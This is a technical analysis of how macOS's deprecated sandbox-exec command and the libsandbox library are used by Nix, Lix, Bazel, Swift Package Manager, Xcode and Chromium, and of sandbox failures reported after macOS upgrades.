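Nix's `sandbox = relaxed` setting applies the sandbox to most builds but exempts fixed-output builds and any package marked `__noChroot`. In *github-runner*, Schmidt added that mark to a package whose tests failed in the sandbox even with local connections allowed, and noted that the relaxed setting was becoming more popular on macOS. On a Mac, a package can add its own SBPL rules only in relaxed mode. Lix's *Don't allow sandbox profile except in relaxed mode* explains that a package could otherwise use those rules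 to escape the strict sandbox.

### What "off" still includes

Nix uses libsandbox even with `sandbox = false`. The 2024 code then applies a minimal profile that permits everything except creating setuid or setgid files. These programs run with the rights of their owner or group, whoever starts them, so a build that left one behind could defeat the separation between Nix's build accounts. Lix's *sandbox setting is a horrifying field of landmines of implementation complexity* likewise says that the sandbox mainly protects packagers from their own mistakes, but that part of it is necessary for security.

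In *Can't build on mac os anymore*, imran-iq (2026) reported in February 2026 that every build failed even with the sandbox turned off, because Lix still applied this minimal profile. After an update to a development version of Lix, the sandbox library gave the error "no version specified". The first line of a profile has to give a version, and the library evidently hadn't received one. Builds ran again on a Lix version from a few days earlier, so the fault lay in Lix, not in a macOS update. But Apple could cause the same failure for everyone by making libsandbox reject the minimal profile.

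Because a profile is permanent, turning Nix's sandbox off also shouldn't help a program like lowdown. The build process still has a sandbox, even if its rules forbid almost nothing.

### Lix's proposal and the build farm

In June 2024, jade, a Lix developer, proposed making `relaxed` the default sandbox setting on macOS for a release or two and then turning the sandbox fully on. The proposal was still open in May 2026. The sandbox is off by default outside Linux in Lix 2.94, according to its manual, and the release notes for 2.95, which Lix (2026) updated until 8 May, list no change to that default. According to the implementation discussion, nixpkgs needs more work first. Some contributors would prefer a looser default profile that blocks builds from accessing Homebrew's files and the network, with stricter profiles for packages whose maintainers want them.

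Jade's case relied partly on Hydra, the official build farm that compiles nixpkgs and supplies prebuilt packages to users. Jade wrote that the sandbox was already enabled on Hydra's Macs, in which case turning it on for users should break little. Another contributor disagreed and quoted a macOS maintainer: "Hydra doesn't have the sandbox enabled."

The maintainer's account is more convincing because it includes a specific failure. Some packages had built correctly in the sandbox but failed on Hydra, where they used the system's copy of Python. Nix's full profile would have prevented that by blocking access to it. NixOS Wiki's *Nix (package manager)* says that official Hydra builds use sandboxing, but it doesn't mention Macs separately and may be describing Linux. The Mac builders probably did not use the full sandbox when the discussion took place, though confirming this would require their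 settings.

If so, Nix provides less evidence for the sandbox's durability than its size would suggest. Hydra compiles far more packages than any individual user, so it would be the best place to notice that a macOS update had changed the effect of a rule. But with only the minimal profile in force there, its builds would reveal a failure to load a profile and almost nothing about the detailed rules. Users who have enabled the sandbox themselves would have to find such changes.

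### What each tool would lose

If Apple removed /usr/bin/sandbox-exec but left libsandbox in place, Bazel would fall back to processwrapper-sandbox by default. Undeclared headers would still cause errors, but Bazel could no longer stop a faulty script from writing to the wrong folder or enforce a request to block the network. Users who didn't read the build summary might not notice the change. Teams that had specified darwin-sandbox would get an error instead.

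Current versions of Nix and Lix would keep working because they no longer start builds through `sandbox-exec`. Versions of Nix from before the 2024 correction start every outside builder through it, even when the user has set `sandbox = false`, so almost nothing would build until the user upgraded.

Nix would be worse off than Bazel if Apple kept the command but stopped libsandbox from accepting custom profiles. Bazel would lose no more than in the previous case, because sandbox-exec relies on the same library, so Bazel's check should fail and the fallback should take over. Nix users could still download prebuilt packages, but they couldn't build anything on a Mac, and many need to. Imran-iq's failed builds, for example, were for the configuration of the user's own Mac.

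Nix's `sandbox-fallback` setting, on by default, is supposed to disable sandboxing when the kernel doesn't allow it. But when the call to libsandbox fails, the 2024 code exits without checking the setting. Nix's developers could release a version that skips the call, as the code already does when a variable intended for tests is set. Builds would then run again, but without the rule against setuid files. If Apple deleted the function instead of making it return an error, Nix might not even start, because the program refers to the function by name.

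Bazel and Nix check only that the sandbox starts, so neither would detect a change in its behavior that produced no error. The projects' own tests might not catch such a change either. Tests for Lix, a fork of Nix, run without the sandbox on macOS, according to *Tests always run with sandbox disabled on darwin*.

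## How Apple's own build tools and Chromium use it, and whether that protects others

Apple's Swift Package Manager, Swift compiler and Xcode all start programs through sandbox-exec, and Google's Chromium browser calls libsandbox, the library underneath it. Outside developers often find this reassuring, since Apple seems unlikely to remove something that both it and Google need. Whether they are right to depends on which part of the sandbox each program uses, and on who could change the program if Apple removed that part.

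### A Swift manifest is a program

Every Swift package has a manifest, a file called Package.swift that gives the package's name, its contents and the other packages it needs. Some build systems keep such information in a data format like JSON, which a tool can read without running anything. A Swift manifest is source code, and Swift Package Manager has to compile and run it to learn what the package contains. Nothing limits the code to describing a package:

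```
// swift-tools-version: 6.0
import Foundation
import PackageDescription

let package = Package(name: "Greeter")
try? FileManager.default.removeItem(atPath: "/Users/ana/notes.txt")
```

The last line deletes one of Ana's files. She might never open this manifest, because Greeter could be a dependency of a dependency. The manifest would run before she had compiled or started any of Greeter's own code.

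In *What does --disable-sandbox do for Swift Package Manager?*, a developer had seen advice to turn the sandbox off because it conflicts with Homebrew's, and asked what the sandbox was for. The answer was that it prevents manifests from running arbitrary code. More precisely, it lets the code run but limits what the code can do. With the sandbox on, the deletion above fails with EPERM, `try?` discards the error, and the package loads normally.

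### The command and its profile

In the Swift 6.0.3 source published by Debian, a function called `apply` receives the command that the package manager is about to run. On a Mac, it writes a profile and returns a longer command, which begins with `/usr/bin/sandbox-exec -p` and the text of the profile. With the default settings, the profile amounts to this:

```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(import "system.sb")     ; basic permissions, from macOS
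(allow file-read*)       ; read any file
(allow process*)         ; start other programs
(allow mach-lookup       ; contact one system service
    (global-name "com.apple.lsd.mapdb"))
```

This profile is meant to block all network access and all file changes. It does not keep files private, so Greeter's manifest could read Ana's passwords if she kept them in a text file, though it would have trouble sending them anywhere. According to a code comment, the developers would have liked to allow reading only the package and its dependencies, but "all kinds of system locations need to be accessible". Bazel's profile does not keep files private either.

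The package manager can add permissions for particular jobs, such as writing to temporary folders or connecting to certain network ports. Packages written for Swift versions before 5.3 get slightly looser rules because the package manager used to interpret their manifests instead of compiling them.

The order of the rules matters. Suppose the Greeter package is stored inside /tmp, and a job needs to write temporary files to /tmp without changing the package. The code first allows writing to /tmp, then forbids writing to Greeter's folder, and then allows writing to any folders inside it that the job is supposed to change. This works only if later rules override earlier ones, a behavior Apple has never documented for outside developers.

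One of the optional rules may not work. When a job has network access, the profile also allows writes to a cache database, because blocking them would fill the log with errors. The rule treats the database path, `/Users/*/Library/Caches/*/Cache.db*`, as a regular expression, although it looks like a shell wildcard. If SBPL follows the usual regular expression conventions, `/*` means any number of slashes, so the pattern wouldn't match anything in /Users/ana/Library/Caches. The rule would then have no effect, and the only symptom would be extra lines in the log.

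### The imported rules

The third line of the profile imports system.sb, a file of rules that comes with macOS. A profile Apple published for one of its own services, which works with the Keychain password store, also starts with `(deny default)` and this import.

Every manifest's profile imports system.sb, so part of it comes from the installed version of macOS. If a system update made programs need a new service at startup, Apple could add a permission to system.sb, and old copies of Swift would keep working. That edit would also loosen every other profile that imports the file, without changes to the tools that wrote those profiles.

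Instead of relying on the shared system.sb file, Apple copied its rules into the profile for the WebKit process that displays web pages, so that WebKit could leave out the ones it didn't need. A browser has good reason to do this because it constantly runs code from strangers, whereas a manifest usually comes from a package that the developer chose, at least indirectly.

### The Swift compiler and newer releases

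The Swift compiler has its own, shorter version of this code for starting the separate programs that expand macros, which are pieces of code that generate other code during compilation. Swift's *Sandbox.cpp*, from version 6.2.3, puts the same `/usr/bin/sandbox-exec -p` in front of the command. Its profile also starts with `(deny default)` and the import, but it grants less than the package manager's. A macro program can look up the size and date of any file but, apart from whatever system.sb allows, can read the contents only of files whose names end in .dylib, the extension for shared libraries. The profile adds no permission to write files.

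The compiler's code was the same in Swift 6.0.3. According to Debian's file listing, the package manager's Sandbox.swift is still present in 6.2.3 and has grown by about a tenth. Swift's developers scheduled the version 6.4 branch for 4 May 2026 and could have changed either call since 6.2.3, so the latest release may behave differently.

Neither function checks that sandbox-exec exists. On Linux, both leave the command unchanged, so manifests and macros run without this sandbox and no error appears. If Apple removed sandbox-exec from macOS, they would try to start a missing program and fail. The package manager then couldn't load a manifest until the user passed `--disable-sandbox`, which would let every manifest do anything the user can do. As of 2018, Swift's developers had no concrete plan for a replacement, according to *Sandbox-exec is deprecated*.

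### Xcode's sandbox for build scripts

Xcode, Apple's main development program, lets developers add shell scripts to a build. A script might copy a file into the finished app or write the build number into the app's settings. Developers can list the files that each script reads and writes, and Xcode uses these lists to decide when to run the script again. Like Bazel, Xcode can miss a change to an unlisted file.

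Apple introduced the ENABLE_USER_SCRIPT_SANDBOXING setting in its *Xcode 14 Release Notes*. When it is on, a script can't access files in the project's source folder, or in the Derived Data folder where Xcode keeps intermediate results, unless the developer has listed them. Apple wrote that the build fails if a script breaks this rule. In Xcode 15, Apple turned the setting on by default for new projects, according to *xcode supply chain security* (2023).

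Some developers learned about the new default from an error message. In *Xcode Build Script Sandboxing*, the Mac developer Daniel Jalkut describes adding a script to a sample app, where `cp`, the standard copying command, could no longer read a file in the project. Jalkut turned the setting off but noted that listing the file would probably have been a better fix. In *PlistBuddy denied writing the plist file with latest Xcode beta?*, a developer whose script edited an app's settings file was also advised to turn the setting off. Another participant called that "easy but not the good answer" and asked for a way to keep the sandbox on.

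*xcode supply chain security* also presents the setting as a defence against malicious scripts. Apple's description supports only part of that claim, because it covers two folders and doesn't mention the network or the rest of the user's files. A script that copied documents from the user's home folder might not break any of the rules Apple described.

Apple's support staff still recommend leaving script sandboxing on. In *Unexpected entry being added to my project's project.pbxproj file by Xcode*, a developer found a disguised shell command in a project file, which Apple's engineers decoded into a script that fetched something from an outside web address. Ed Ford, one of the engineers, asked whether the team had a reason to disable script sandboxing. He said Xcode uses it to prevent undeclared dependencies, and did not claim it would have stopped the script.

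### Three quiet failures in WebKit

Apple's release note doesn't mention sandbox-exec, but the connection between it and the setting appears in WebKit's bug tracker. Fulgham (2026), in *Build WebKit with ENABLE_USER_SCRIPT_SANDBOXING=YES*, proposed turning the setting on so that scripts would reliably rerun when relevant files changed and could be skipped when nothing had. He made the proposal on 22 April, and WebKit's developers adopted it on 15 May 2026.

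Two days later, an Apple engineer found that it had broken parts of the build. Kilzer (2026) explained in *Multiple WebKit framework build phases produce "Operation not permitted" errors* that Xcode generates a profile for each script from its declared inputs and outputs, and that sandbox-exec denies access to anything else. Kilzer described Xcode's behaviour during a build without quoting its source code, but the account is specific and the errors are the ones a sandbox would produce.

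The first script checks that WebKit's header files work together as a module. It compiles a small test file that includes one header, which in turn includes others. Nobody could list all of these in advance, so the sandbox blocked them and the check failed. But the script still updated its output file and reported success, so Xcode continued. The script also didn't record which headers it used, so later builds had no way to determine when to repeat the check.

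Another script creates symbolic links inside the finished WebKit framework. Its list of outputs left out one link needed only on some platforms, because Xcode's lists can't express such a condition. The sandbox blocked that link and allowed the rest, which left the framework incomplete. In the third case, the list of inputs left out the script itself, so the shell couldn't open it, and several WebKit processes lacked three of the settings that the script should have handled.

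Xcode printed "BUILD SUCCEEDED" at the end. All three failures had left messages in the log, but only the first had left one that Xcode labelled as an error. Kilzer's fix went in about five hours after the report.

Apple had promised that a violation would make the build fail, but here it didn't. The sandbox refuses an operation, and the script then has to detect the failure and stop. macOS hadn't changed in this case, and the profiles did what WebKit's developers had asked for. But if a macOS update made a rule stricter, scripts like these could hide the resulting failures in the same way.

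About ten years after deprecating sandbox-exec, Apple was still extending its use to more of its own code, and its support staff were recommending a feature that depends on it. This makes imminent removal seem unlikely, although the people who maintain WebKit and Xcode may not know what the sandbox team plans.

### Chromium applies the sandbox before loading the browser

Chromium has used the macOS sandbox since at least June 2009, when the Chromium Blog described it in *Google Chrome, Sandboxing, and Mac OS X*. Chromium splits the browser into a main process, which manages windows and files, and helper processes, which do riskier jobs such as interpreting web pages. If a malicious page takes over a helper, the sandbox should leave it little to steal or damage.

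In Chromium's original design, each helper warmed up before entering the sandbox. It called various Apple frameworks, which opened the files and connections to system services they needed. Then the helper applied its sandbox profile, and it could keep using those files and connections. Chromium's developers chose this approach because they didn't know how to find out which resources the frameworks used.

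The design document by kerrnel and rsesek explains why Chromium dropped the warm-up. The set of resources changed with every macOS update, and no profile listed it. Apple might change a font framework so that it opened a connection to a powerful system service. Every Chromium helper would then hold that connection, and an attacker could use it. The document says a new macOS release could significantly increase what attackers could reach, "and we would not know".

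The V2 design reverses the order. The browser starts a small helper program linked only to libsandbox and the basic system library. It sends the helper a profile and variables, such as the location of the user's home folder, through a pipe. The helper applies the profile by calling sandbox_init_with_parameters before it loads the Chromium Framework, the library that contains most of the browser's code and brings in Apple's frameworks.

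The helper has to be this small because some libraries run setup code when they load, before the program's main function starts. If the helper linked directly to Apple's larger frameworks, that code could open resources before the sandbox was in place. By May 2020, Chromium used V2 for every process type except the graphics process.

Kerrnel and rsesek describe the choice as a trade between two risks. Because the V2 profile blocks anything it doesn't list, Apple is more likely to break Chromium by changing what a framework needs, but an attacker can't benefit from unlisted resources. For example, if the font framework started using a new service, text might stop appearing properly, and somebody would have to decide whether to permit the service. Chromium's developers preferred this to a change they couldn't see.

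### What breaks in Chromium

Profile syntax also differs between macOS versions. Chromium's *Fix seatbelt profile issue on macOS 10.10* describes a profile change that fixed how buttons and other form controls were drawn on macOS 10.14 but used syntax that 10.10 didn't have. Everyone on 10.10 immediately got Chromium's "Aw, Snap" error page instead of a website. Apple doesn't publish a list of which syntax works on which version, so Chromium's developers have to find out by testing.

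Chromium's *The Mac Sandbox* tells developers to start with a profile that denies everything, run the new type of process, and check the log for blocked operations. For each one, they should decide whether to allow it, have the main browser process perform it, or change the code to avoid it. The guide also warns that unit tests don't run in the sandbox, so a feature can pass its tests and fail in the real browser.

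Chromium now depends on more of libsandbox's internals than the 2020 design did. According to the guide, it compiles each profile and sends the result to the new process, which applies it. *Sandboxing on macOS* notes that this avoids recompiling when a program starts many processes with the same rules. The code from Chromium (2016) compiens and applies profiles with sandbox_compile_string and sandbox_apply, two more functions that Apple doesn't document. It also declares by hand the structure that holds a compiled profile, including the order of its fields. If Apple rearranged those fields, Chromium's calls could fail even though the functions still existed.

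Chromium uses a wrapper around deprecated sandbox functions because Apple supplied no replacements suitable for Chrome, according to a comment in the code (Chromium, 2016). One of these functions, which frees error messages, has been marked as unavailable since macOS 10.8, and the wrapper suppresses the compiler's warning. The wrapper also refers to kSBXProfilePureComputation, the strictest named profile, which was missing from the header when Janiyan built OpenSSH in August 2026.

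None of this code runs sandbox-exec.

### The argument from Chrome

In the change to lowdown, Emily argued that Apple would never remove the interface because Apple built the App Sandbox on it and uses it to protect services throughout macOS, and because Chrome and Nix use it too. The developer Mike Hearn made a similar case on Hacker News in June 2025, replying to simonw, who had complained that everybody still depended on a deprecated tool. Hearn wrote that Seatbelt would stay because removing it or breaking compatibility would break Chrome. He expected possible lawsuits and damaged relations with other companies if Apple did so without coordination.

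Apple's use of the sandbox is convincing evidence that the part inside the kernel will last. Apple's engineers still write profiles for it. In April 2026 alone, *Sandbox profiles preprocessed without -fsanitize* (Lewis, 2026) reported a fault in how one of WebKit's build systems prepared profiles, and *Remove CPU checks in sandbox definition file on macOS* (Vollan, 2026) simplified a macOS profile. Apple would have to replace the protection for Safari and much of macOS before it could abandon the mechanism.

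But Apple can keep the kernel mechanism without letting anyone else write profiles, as it already does on iPhones and iPads. *Sandboxing on macOS* explains that those devices share much of the implementation, and that third-party apps on them must be sandboxed but can't supply custom profiles. Apple's reliance on the mechanism is therefore weak evidence that Nix or Bazel will be able to use it.

Chrome is better evidence on that point, because Google is an outside company and writes its own profiles. Apple can't stop accepting those profiles on the Mac without breaking one of the most widely used browsers. This protects the libsandbox functions that Chromium calls, and Nix, which uses one of them. It doesn't protect the command itself, because Chrome would start as usual if Apple deleted /usr/bin/sandbox-exec.

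People often miss this distinction. In Igor_Wiwi's thread, one commenter asked which major programs depend on sandbox-exec, and another listed Firefox, Safari and Chrome among them. After Hearn's reply, Simonw accepted that only sandbox-exec was deprecated, not Seatbelt. That is also slightly wrong, because Apple has deprecated sandbox_init too.

| Software | What it uses | If Apple deleted only the command | Who would have to respond |
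|---|---|---|---|
| App Sandbox and Apple's system services | Kernel mechanism, with Apple's profiles | No effect | Nobody |
| Safari's engine, WebKit | libsandbox | No effect on the browser | Nobody |
| Chromium | libsandbox | No effect | Nobody |
| Current Nix | libsandbox | No effect | Nobody |
| Swift Package Manager and compiler | sandbox-exec | Manifests and macros fail | Apple and the Swift project |
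| Xcode's sandboxed scripts | sandbox-exec | Scripts probably fail | Apple |
| Bazel | sandbox-exec | Weaker sandbox, or an error if the user required this one | Bazel's developers and users |

Even for libsandbox, Hearn's argument applies only to an uncoordinated change, a limit Hearn partly stated, because that is what would lead to lawsuits and bad relations. Apple could tell Google in advance, agree on a new interface and give Chrome time to move. The developers of a small build tool might hear about the change only when everyone else did.

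Chrome's use of Seatbelt also protects only the rules that Chrome uses. Hearn himself wrote that using Seatbelt correctly requires expert knowledge of macOS internals, which change with every release. In the same thread, a commenter called bdash wrote that outsiders who write custom profiles almost inevitably build in details of Apple's frameworks. Apple's profiles contain such details too, but Apple can update them whenever the frameworks change.

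### Apple can change its own tools

Sandbox-exec is protected from removal because Swift and Xcode depend on it, but Apple controls or heavily influences both. It could release a version of macOS without sandbox-exec alongside an Xcode that calls libsandbox directly. This wouldn't take much work, since Nix made the same switch in 2024 and Apple owns the library.

Swift's developers have adjusted the package manager's sandbox before. Swift's *LLVM ERROR* describes builds that failed with an output error around the time of Xcode 9 because the compiler had started writing temporary files where the package manager's profile didn't allow them. A maintainer reproduced the problem and suggested `--disable-sandbox` as a temporary workaround, and the team planned to widen the profile. The compiler and package manager belonged to the same project, so the people who understood the cause could also fix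 it. A Bazel developer who ran into an equivalent change in macOS would have to work out the cause from outside Apple.

Old Swift releases are harder for Apple to deal with. Swift 6.0.3 and 6.2.3 both contain the fixed path /usr/bin/sandbox-exec, and a later release can't change copies that developers have already installed. Swift updates also don't depend on macOS updates. Developers could get version 6.2.4 in Xcode 26.3, as a separate download or through the Swiftly installer. If a team stays on an old version to keep its builds stable, its packages could all fail to load after it installs a new macOS.

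Apple sometimes needs people to use old versions of Xcode. In the Xcode 14 release notes, it told developers working with iOS 15.7 to go back to Xcode 13.4.1. But the same notes show that Apple doesn't guarantee that every combination of Xcode and macOS will work. Some code could fail to build with Xcode 14 on the macOS 13 beta, and one of the two suggested remedies was to use a Mac running the previous version of macOS. Xcode 14 also removed Apple's older build system.

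Users can turn off sandboxing in both tools, so removing `sandbox-exec` would cause Apple fewer problems. Someone with an old Swift could pass `--disable-sandbox`, and someone with an old Xcode project could set script sandboxing to NO. They would lose protection, but their builds would probably work again, and Apple could recommend upgrading as the proper fix. Old releases therefore give Apple a reason to keep the command for a few years after its newest tools stop needing it, but probably not indefinitely.

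They do even less to preserve the effect of each rule. If macOS stopped enforcing `(deny default)` for file writes, old copies of Swift would load Greeter's manifest as usual, and the manifest would delete Ana's notes.

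## What broke between macOS releases: reports from build systems

Users of Bazel and Nix have reported several sandbox failures after upgrading macOS. Some happened because Apple had changed how the sandbox or an ordinary program behaved. In other cases the upgrade was a coincidence, or the fault was years old. Only Apple's changes are evidence about how stable the interface is.

### A path that stopped matching on Big Sur

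Since macOS 10.15, a Mac's startup disk has had two volumes, a protected one for the system and a writable one for everything else. The writable volume appears at /System/Volumes/Data. Apple connects the two with firm links, which make a folder on the writable volume also appear in its traditional place. For example, /Users and /System/Volumes/Data/Users are the same folder. The file /usr/share/firmlinks lists the linked folders.

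The user who opened Bazel issue 13766 in 2021 kept source code in /System/Volumes/Data/export, which is not one of those folders, and told Bazel to create its sandbox folders there too. On macOS 10.15 (Catalina), the build succeeded, with 533 of its 2,915 steps running in darwin-sandbox. On macOS 11.4 (Big Sur), the same commands ended in an error. Bazel's profile would have contained a rule roughly like this:

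```
(allow file-write*
    (subpath "/System/Volumes/Data/export/home/tester/bazel/sandbox-dir"))
```

Chromium's developers ran into what looks like the same fault and described it in a comment in their shared profile. On macOS 11 and 12, the sandbox drops /System/Volumes/Data from the path of a file that is on the data volume but outside Apple's listed folders. It checks /export/home/tester instead of /System/Volumes/Data/export/home/tester, so a rule with the long path doesn't match and the kernel refuses access. They considered this a macOS bug and linked to a report filed with Apple, FB9738355. The bug didn't appear to affect macOS 10.15, although that version also has two volumes.

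The App Sandbox may have had the same problem. In *Error `sandbox_extension_issue_file` when resolving security-scoped bookmark of file under `/System/Volumes/Data/...`*, a developer on Apple's forum reported that security-scoped bookmarks failed for files in /System/Volumes/Data/Test but worked for files in /Users, on both macOS 11.6.2 and 12.1. These bookmarks let a sandboxed app reopen files that the user chose earlier. Somebody suggested, as a guess, that Apple hadn't updated the sandbox's path checks for the two-volume disk.

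Bazel's fix took only a few lines. Bazel had been resolving symbolic links in the sandbox folder's path and putting the result in the profile, a step its developers added because /dev/shm is a link to /run/shm on some Linux systems. *Don't resolve symlinks for --sandbox_base* skips that step on Macs, which have neither folder. Bazel's developers accepted it on 17 January 2022, about fourteen months after Apple released Big Sur.

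Chromium's workaround is probably the safer one because it keeps the original rule and adds a second for the short path. If Apple fixed the bug, the kernel would check the long path again, and Bazel's rule could stop matching if it contained only the short path. Apple may already have fixed it, since Chromium's comment mentions only macOS 11 and 12, but the comment may date from when 12 was the newest version.

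The failure was easy to notice because the rule granted access. A deny rule would have failed silently. For example, if an allow-default profile forbids reading /System/Volumes/Data/export/keys but the sandbox checks the path as /export/keys, the rule doesn't match and the program reads the keys.

Bazel's tests include a deny rule that has no effect, though not because of any change Apple made. One test blocks a folder and then tries to read from it. On a Mac, /var is a symbolic link to /private/var, and a comment by Bazel's developers notes that sandbox-exec doesn't resolve such links, so blocking /var/log doesn't work. The comment's author was unsure whether Bazel should resolve the links itself. That would help here, but resolving links broke the write rule on Big Sur. Nix's developers avoid the problem for some files by listing both paths, such as /etc/hosts and /private/etc/hosts.

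### When ordinary programs need another file

Nix's deny-default profile can fail even when the sandbox works as before, because an ordinary program may start to need a file that the profile doesn't list.

This happened with the shell in macOS 10.15. Many build scripts start /bin/sh, which the standard nixpkgs build environment permitted. Apple had replaced /bin/sh with a small program that starts the shell linked at /private/var/select/sh, or bash if there is no link. The profile didn't permit bash, so builds that had worked on 10.14 failed. Lix's copy of the code history includes the error, "Failed to exec /bin/bash as variant for /bin/sh".

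*Sandbox issue with macOS 10.15 and proposed fix, looking for feedback* proposed two solutions. The first was to add bash to the list of system files that nixpkgs permits, but this would change the build instructions for every Mac package and force Nix to rebuild them all. The second, which the original poster leaned towards, was to make Nix permit bash on 10.15 whenever a package permitted /bin/sh. Another participant worried that builds might then use Apple's old version of bash by mistake.

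The contributor also wanted to block the link at /private/var/select/sh, so that builds would always get bash whatever shell the user had chosen, but didn't know which rule would apply if a profile both allowed and denied the same path. Nix's developers ended up allowing access to the link.

Big Sur caused a similar problem. Programs find the macOS version by reading SystemVersion.plist, which Nix already permitted. On Big Sur, many also opened SystemVersionCompat.plist. Emily (2021), in *sandbox*, traced the two requests and found that Python and GNU `cat` made both, while Apple's `cat` didn't. Emily assumed that Apple had added a hook to the system library because some programs expected Big Sur's version number to be 10.16 and others expected 11.

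Emily's new rule fixed many sandboxed builds on 17 May 2021, six months after Big Sur's release. Chromium's profile permits the same file.

Chromium also has a rule that applies only to macOS 13 and later. It lets the browser load system libraries from cryptexes, disk images that Apple can update separately from the rest of the system. According to a comment, the paths come from dyld-support.sb, a profile that Apple ships with macOS 13. Outside developers can compare Apple's profiles between releases to find new requirements that Apple doesn't announce.

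### The OpenSSL configuration file

The role of macOS is less certain in another case. Lix's *Nix#9625 aarch64-darwin*, a copy of Nix issue 9625, describes a build of Rust packages that failed with a permissions error for /private/etc/ssl/openssl.cnf, a configuration file for the OpenSSL encryption library. The build succeeded with the sandbox turned off, so the sandbox was clearly blocking something the build needed.

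The reporter had built the same thing before without trouble, and guessed that the cause was their recent update to macOS 14.2, released in December 2023. That is plausible, because Nix pins the versions of most tools a build uses, so the same build description should behave the same way until something outside it changes.

But the reporter didn't compare macOS 14.1 with 14.2 or identify the program that opened the file. A change to Nix or to the user's sandbox settings could have had the same effect. Emily's diagnosis of the Big Sur failures was better supported because it included a trace of the file requests. Lix's copy of the issue contains no confirmed cause and no fix, so a macOS change is at most a suspected cause.

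### Profiles too large to compile

Nix also reaches fixed limits in libsandbox. In *Crashing in sandbox-exec (FB16964888)*, Lovelace quotes an error in which a "pattern serialization length" of 66,460 exceeded the maximum of 65,535. That maximum is the largest number that fits in 16 bits, so the compiled format probably stores the length in two bytes.

A profile gets this large because Nix adds a line for every direct and indirect dependency, as the older code preserved by Lix shows. A package that combines hundreds of others can have thousands of dependencies.

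The function names in Lovelace's crash trace suggest that libsandbox combines the paths in these lines into a finite-state automaton, which reads a path character by character and branches where the permitted paths differ. Paths that begin the same way can share the first part of the automaton. Repeating a path adds nothing to it, and neither does listing a file in a folder that the profile already allows.

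Storing shared prefixes once saves little space with Nix's paths. Each path begins with /nix/store/, followed by a 32-character hash that differs for every package. Two hashes usually diverge after a character or two, so libsandbox has to store most of each one separately.

In *darwin build failure on drvs with many dependencies*, lheckemann (2025) tested a package with about 1,500 dependencies, each of which only created an empty file. The build stopped because a "data object length" of 65,730 exceeded the same maximum of 65,535. That is about 44 units (presumably bytes) per dependency, which is nearly the length of each path.

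Larger profiles gave less helpful errors. With 3,000 dependencies, the process that sets up the build crashed with a bus error, a kind of invalid memory access. With 10,000, the only explanation was "failed to configure sandbox". In all three tests, the Nix build failed instead of running without the sandbox.

Lovelace also describes a separate failure, in which libsandbox aborts because a check in its function push_jne_instr fails. The "jne" probably stands for "jump if not equal", an instruction that would make the kernel skip to the next alternative when a character in a path doesn't match. The check limits how far the kernel can skip, and a long list of paths can exceed that limit. In Lix's *Excessive darwin sandbox entries can cause Apple's sandbox code to throw an assert*, a developer found that one test triggered the failure only when the Nix store had a much longer path, but didn't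 know why.

Both failures appear in a log that dhess (2020) saved on 18 February 2020, so they were not new in 2025. Neither came from a change by Apple. One package had a pattern length of 190,684, almost three times the maximum, and another failed the push_jne_instr check. Their names, system-path and system-applications, suggest that each gathered software for a whole machine, which would explain why they had so many dependencies.

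The check was on line 186 of Apple's source file in 2020 and line 240 in March 2025, so Apple evidently edited the file but kept the limit.

Nix and Lix worked around the length limit about five years after dhess's log. According to Lovelace, pull request 12570 did this for Nix. Lix's developers split the profile into parts, and already had a patch under review when lheckemann reported the problem on 20 March 2025. The solution wasn't obvious, because in earlier experiments the reported length had stayed the same no matter how the paths were divided among allow rules.

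The push_jne_instr failure was harder to avoid. A Lix developer still hit it with the sandbox patch applied and reported it to Apple, but doubted that Apple would fix it. Apple's support engineer replied that custom profiles are unsupported but that the sandbox team might help. Affected users can turn off the full sandbox. Nix then applies only its minimal profile, which lists no dependencies and so stays far below the limits.

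Bazel is unlikely to reach these limits because its profile allows most operations by default and lists only a few folders.

### Sandboxes inside sandboxes

In October 2024, Lix stopped building on some Macs recently upgraded to macOS 15. *Lix on aarch64-darwin fails to build* (dinckelman, 2024) describes a failure in the step that used the Markdown converter lowdown to create a manual page. Nix had already sandboxed the build, so when lowdown tried to sandbox itself, it received the error "Operation not permitted" and exited.

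A Lix developer traced dinckelman's build failure to a recent change in nixpkgs rather than to the macOS update. Dinckelman was running macOS 15.0 and had already made a repair that Nix needed after the upgrade. Lix's developers prepared a fix for the current code and another for version 2.91, the release dinckelman was trying to build.

A second user had the same error on macOS 15.0.1 with Nix's sandbox setting turned off, presumably because Nix still applied the minimal profile.

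Whether such a conflict causes a visible failure depends on the inner program. Lowdown stopped the build, as Xcode's tools do under Homebrew, but Bazel by default falls back to its weaker method and continues.

### The cases compared

| Case | macOS version | Changed by Apple? | Loud or silent | Who responded, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/bin/sh` starts bash (Nix) | 10.15 | Yes | Loud | Nix's developers; date unclear |
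| SystemVersionCompat.plist blocked (Nix) | 11 | Yes, apparently | Loud | Emily, six months after release |
| Data-volume path doesn't match (Bazel) | 11; Chromium also lists 12 | Yes | Loud for allow rules | Bazel's developers, fourteen months after release |
| openssl.cnf blocked (Nix) | 14.2 suspected | Unconfirmed | Loud | No confirmed fix |
| Profile exceeds 65,535 (Nix and Lix) | Reported since 2020 | No | Loud | Nix's and Lix's developers, about five years after the 2020 log |
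| push_jne_instr check fails (Nix and Lix) | Reported since 2020; seen on 15.3.2 | No | Loud | Reported to Apple in 2025; no confirmed fix |
| lowdown can't sandbox itself (Lix) | 15.0 and 15.0.1 | No, nixpkgs changed | Loud | Lix's developers; date unclear |
| Block on /var/log has no effect (Bazel) | Not tied to a release | No | Silent | Bazel's developers noted it in a test |

The delays in the table start from a macOS release or an early log, not from the day somebody reported the fault, so a project with a long delay may still have fixed the problem quickly once its developers knew about it.

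In the three cases where Apple's changes caused trouble, sandbox-exec was still present and the profiles still compiled, but a path no longer matched or an ordinary program needed something new. Checking that the command exists would have missed these problems, but running a real build on a macOS beta could have revealed them all.

### What bug reports leave out

The table can't show how often macOS updates break sandboxed builds, because nobody knows how many sandboxed builds there are. Nix's sandbox is off by default on Macs, so many Nix users could not have encountered a fault in its full profile. Users whose builds keep working after an update also don't file reports.

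All three changes attributed to Apple came with macOS 10.15 and 11. Later releases may have caused fewer problems for build tools, or developers may have found the problems in beta versions and fixed them before users noticed. Chromium, for example, has a rule for macOS 13, which shows that developers made an adjustment but not whether anyone's browser failed.

The people who filed these reports often had unusual setups. One kept files outside Apple's standard folders, another deliberately built a package with thousands of dependencies, and a third put the Nix store at a long path. Such users run into faults that most people never see, so the risk for an ordinary project may be lower than these reports suggest.

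The reports also mix changes in macOS with changes in the tools. The "no version specified" error that imran-iq reported came from Apple's library, but Lix's developers fixed it in their own program for starting builds. Counting every sandbox error as an Apple change would make macOS look less stable than it is.

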